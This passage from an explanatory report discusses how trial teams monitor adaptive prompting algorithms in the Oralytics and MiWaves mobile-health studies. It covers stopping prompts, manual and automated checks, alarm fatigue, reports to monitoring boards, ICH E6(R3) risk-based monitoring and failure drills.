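| Stop treatment | Cancel all prompts | Investigator | Not for an immediate hazard, but a prompt report must follow |

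Toothbrushing prompts are unlikely to create an immediate hazard. A MiWaves prompt could create one if, for example, it revealed a participant's cannabis use to a violent relative who saw the phone. In that case the investigator should stop the prompts first and report afterwards.

When the problem is the algorithm's learning and the prompts are harmless, the investigator could take the milder step of switching every participant to the fallback probability of 0.5. The software for this already exists, the choices would remain random with a known probability, and the team could reverse the change. The protocol would have to specify who may order the switch and on what evidence.

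Each Oralytics phone stored up to 70 days of the algorithm's choices, so prompts would have continued after the team turned off the algorithm's service. A blank schedule would cancel them, but the phone would fetch it only when the participant opened the app. Staff would have to call participants who didn't open the app and ask them to do so or turn off its notifications. The stored schedules protected participants from outages, but they also prevented a quick stop for anyone who had stopped using the app. Future teams could give the app a remote cancel command and test it before enrolment.

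### Checks by hand and by software

Oralytics staff checked for red failures by hand, while MiWaves automated the checks. Trella and colleagues say automation allowed more comprehensive checks in MiWaves, such as the group rules at each decision point.

The manual check was dull, and people who almost never find anything may stop looking carefully. Staff had 5,530 daily prompt counts to read, from 79 participants who were each in the trial for 70 days. Hardly any of those counts would have been extreme by chance if action probabilities stayed near 0.5.

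Checking daily gives staff another chance to catch a fault they missed. Suppose they notice an extreme count four times out of five, and that each day's check is independent. They would then miss a lasting fault three days in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, but would miss a one-day fault 20 per cent of the time. The checks are probably not independent, though, since someone who misreads a column on Monday may misread it again on Tuesday.

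Software can apply the same threshold every time, but only to conditions that someone anticipated. It can also stop working unnoticed, because a broken check and a healthy trial both produce no emails. The unexplained absence of run alerts in MiWaves shows how hard it is to tell the two apart afterwards. A daily message listing how many checks ran, and on how many participants, would let staff tell them apart.

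The blank schedules are the best argument for keeping people involved. No rule covered them, but staff noticed the problem because the dashboard showed the outcome for participants as well as the errors the software reported. A good division of work would have software check the fixed thresholds and staff spend a few minutes a day checking a few outcomes, such as the number of phones with prompts and the number of new brushing records.

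### Alarm fatigue

When most automatic alerts need no action, people begin to respond slowly or ignore them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. In a 2014 *PLoS ONE* study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitor alarms of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged about 89 per cent of them false.

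Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a study published in 2015. Nurses responded more slowly to alarms when the previous two hours had included more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so other features of those periods may have contributed to the delay.

Emails to developers resemble on-screen reminders more than bedside alarms. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when a larger share were repeats.

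The number of alerts was not a problem in Oralytics. Its yellow failures would have produced about 19 emails in ten months, judging by the published wording of the alerts, some of which name a single participant. Each email was about a real failure, so developers had good reason to open the next one.

MiWaves had a greater risk of alarm fatigue because its run flags were prone to false alarms, and a moving window could repeat the same alert at every decision point. These would be red alerts, which staff most need to trust. A daily summary would remove the repeats, but reducing false alarms would require better thresholds.

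Staff should record why they dismiss each alert. If they dismiss 20 alerts from one rule and none came from a fault, the team has evidence that the rule needs changing. The team can usually change it during the trial, because an alert threshold affects what staff see but not the algorithm's choices.

### What a monitoring board should receive

A data and safety monitoring board is a group of independent experts who meet at intervals and recommend whether a trial should continue, change or stop. Trella and colleagues don't specify what a board should receive from an algorithm's monitoring system or which alerts should reach it between meetings, and they don't describe a board's part in any of the incidents.

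A board cannot respond to individual alerts. MiWaves ran for about three months, so a board that met twice a year might have met once during the trial or not at all. Its useful role is to judge whether the team is handling failures well and to advise on the larger decisions, such as suspending the algorithm's learning. For that it needs a short report containing:

- the number of prompts each participant was due to get each week and the number that reached the phone
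- all alerts, including those that staff dismissed, with the number expected by chance
- the time participants spent on each fallback method, and the longest unbroken period
- the share of decision points with missing or unusable records
- each code change, with its date and reason
- complaints and withdrawals, alongside the number of prompts those participants had received

The last item links the software's behavior to its effect on participants. A board would have reason to act if participants who received 12 prompts in a week left the trial twice as often as the rest, whereas the count alone is weak evidence of burden.

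Some failures should reach the board's chair between meetings. A reasonable rule would cover any harm to a participant, any red failure still unrepaired after one business day, and any failure affecting more than a tenth of active participants.

Trella and colleagues planned a second phase of Oralytics for spring 2025, randomized with a control group. In such a trial, an alert about a participant's prompts can reveal that the participant is in the algorithm group. Staff who assess outcomes should therefore not receive the alerts, and only the board should see comparisons between the groups until the trial ends.

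### Risk-based monitoring under ICH E6(R3)

The international guideline now favours monitoring in proportion to risk. According to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), it emphasises assessing risks from the outset and using real-time data to make decisions during a trial. Galio also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration released the final version in September 2025. In the European Union, the principles and first annex took effect in July 2025, after Oralytics and MiWaves had both finished, and the second annex follows in January 2027.

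Under the European Medicines Agency's text, trial teams should identify in advance the factors critical to quality, which are those that protect participants and make the results reliable. In Oralytics these would include the number of prompts, the stored action probabilities and the brushing records. The red flags cover mostly the same factors, so a team that has listed its red failures has already identified some of them.

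The guideline also recommends limits for the trial as a whole, whereas a flag usually concerns one participant or one decision point. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, quotes the guideline's advice to set "pre-specified acceptable ranges", such as quality tolerance limits.

A team might decide that no more than 5 per cent of decision points may have missing or unusable data. In MiWaves, less than 3 per cent of decision points were skipped, which would support the decision to leave that fault alone. The seven Oralytics participants with unusable data accounted for about 9 per cent of planned decision points, which would have required a review. The limit would have helped only if somebody had been checking during the trial whether the saved records were usable.

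The text also requires that computer systems be fit for purpose and tested in proportion to risk. This testing should cover the monitoring system too, since staff rely on it to find failures elsewhere. The principles leave the thresholds, response times and testing methods to each trial.

### Preparing the software and the people

The Oralytics development team had two people, and the MiWaves team had one. If only one person understands a system, failures may go unfixed while that person is ill or asleep. The agreement between teams should therefore name a deputy who has the passwords and written instructions needed to restart the system.

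Ghosh and colleagues recommend that developers first test the whole system with artificial data, then let a small group use it under supervision. Oralytics had a beta phase with internal staff, then a small 35-day pilot in spring 2023. MiWaves had two small beta phases.

A 35-day pilot will miss most rare failures. The main Oralytics trial had two outages of the algorithm's service in about 280 days. At that rate, the pilot has a 22 per cent chance of including an outage, so the team would probably start the trial without having seen its response to one.

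Ghosh and colleagues suggest stress-testing the monitoring system to confirm that it consistently captures failures. The team can also cause faults deliberately to test how staff respond. For example, it could disconnect a test copy of the system from its database on a Friday evening, without warning staff, and record when the alert email arrives, who reads it, when that person contacts the right team and when the system works again. A second drill could put a blank schedule on a test phone to find out whether staff notice a fault that produces no alert.

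One successful drill proves little about how reliably staff will notice faults. Even if they found all ten planted faults, their true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, since staff with that rate would still find all ten about one time in twenty. The team should therefore continue the drills with made-up participants after enrolment begins, and keep those participants' data out of the algorithm's learning.
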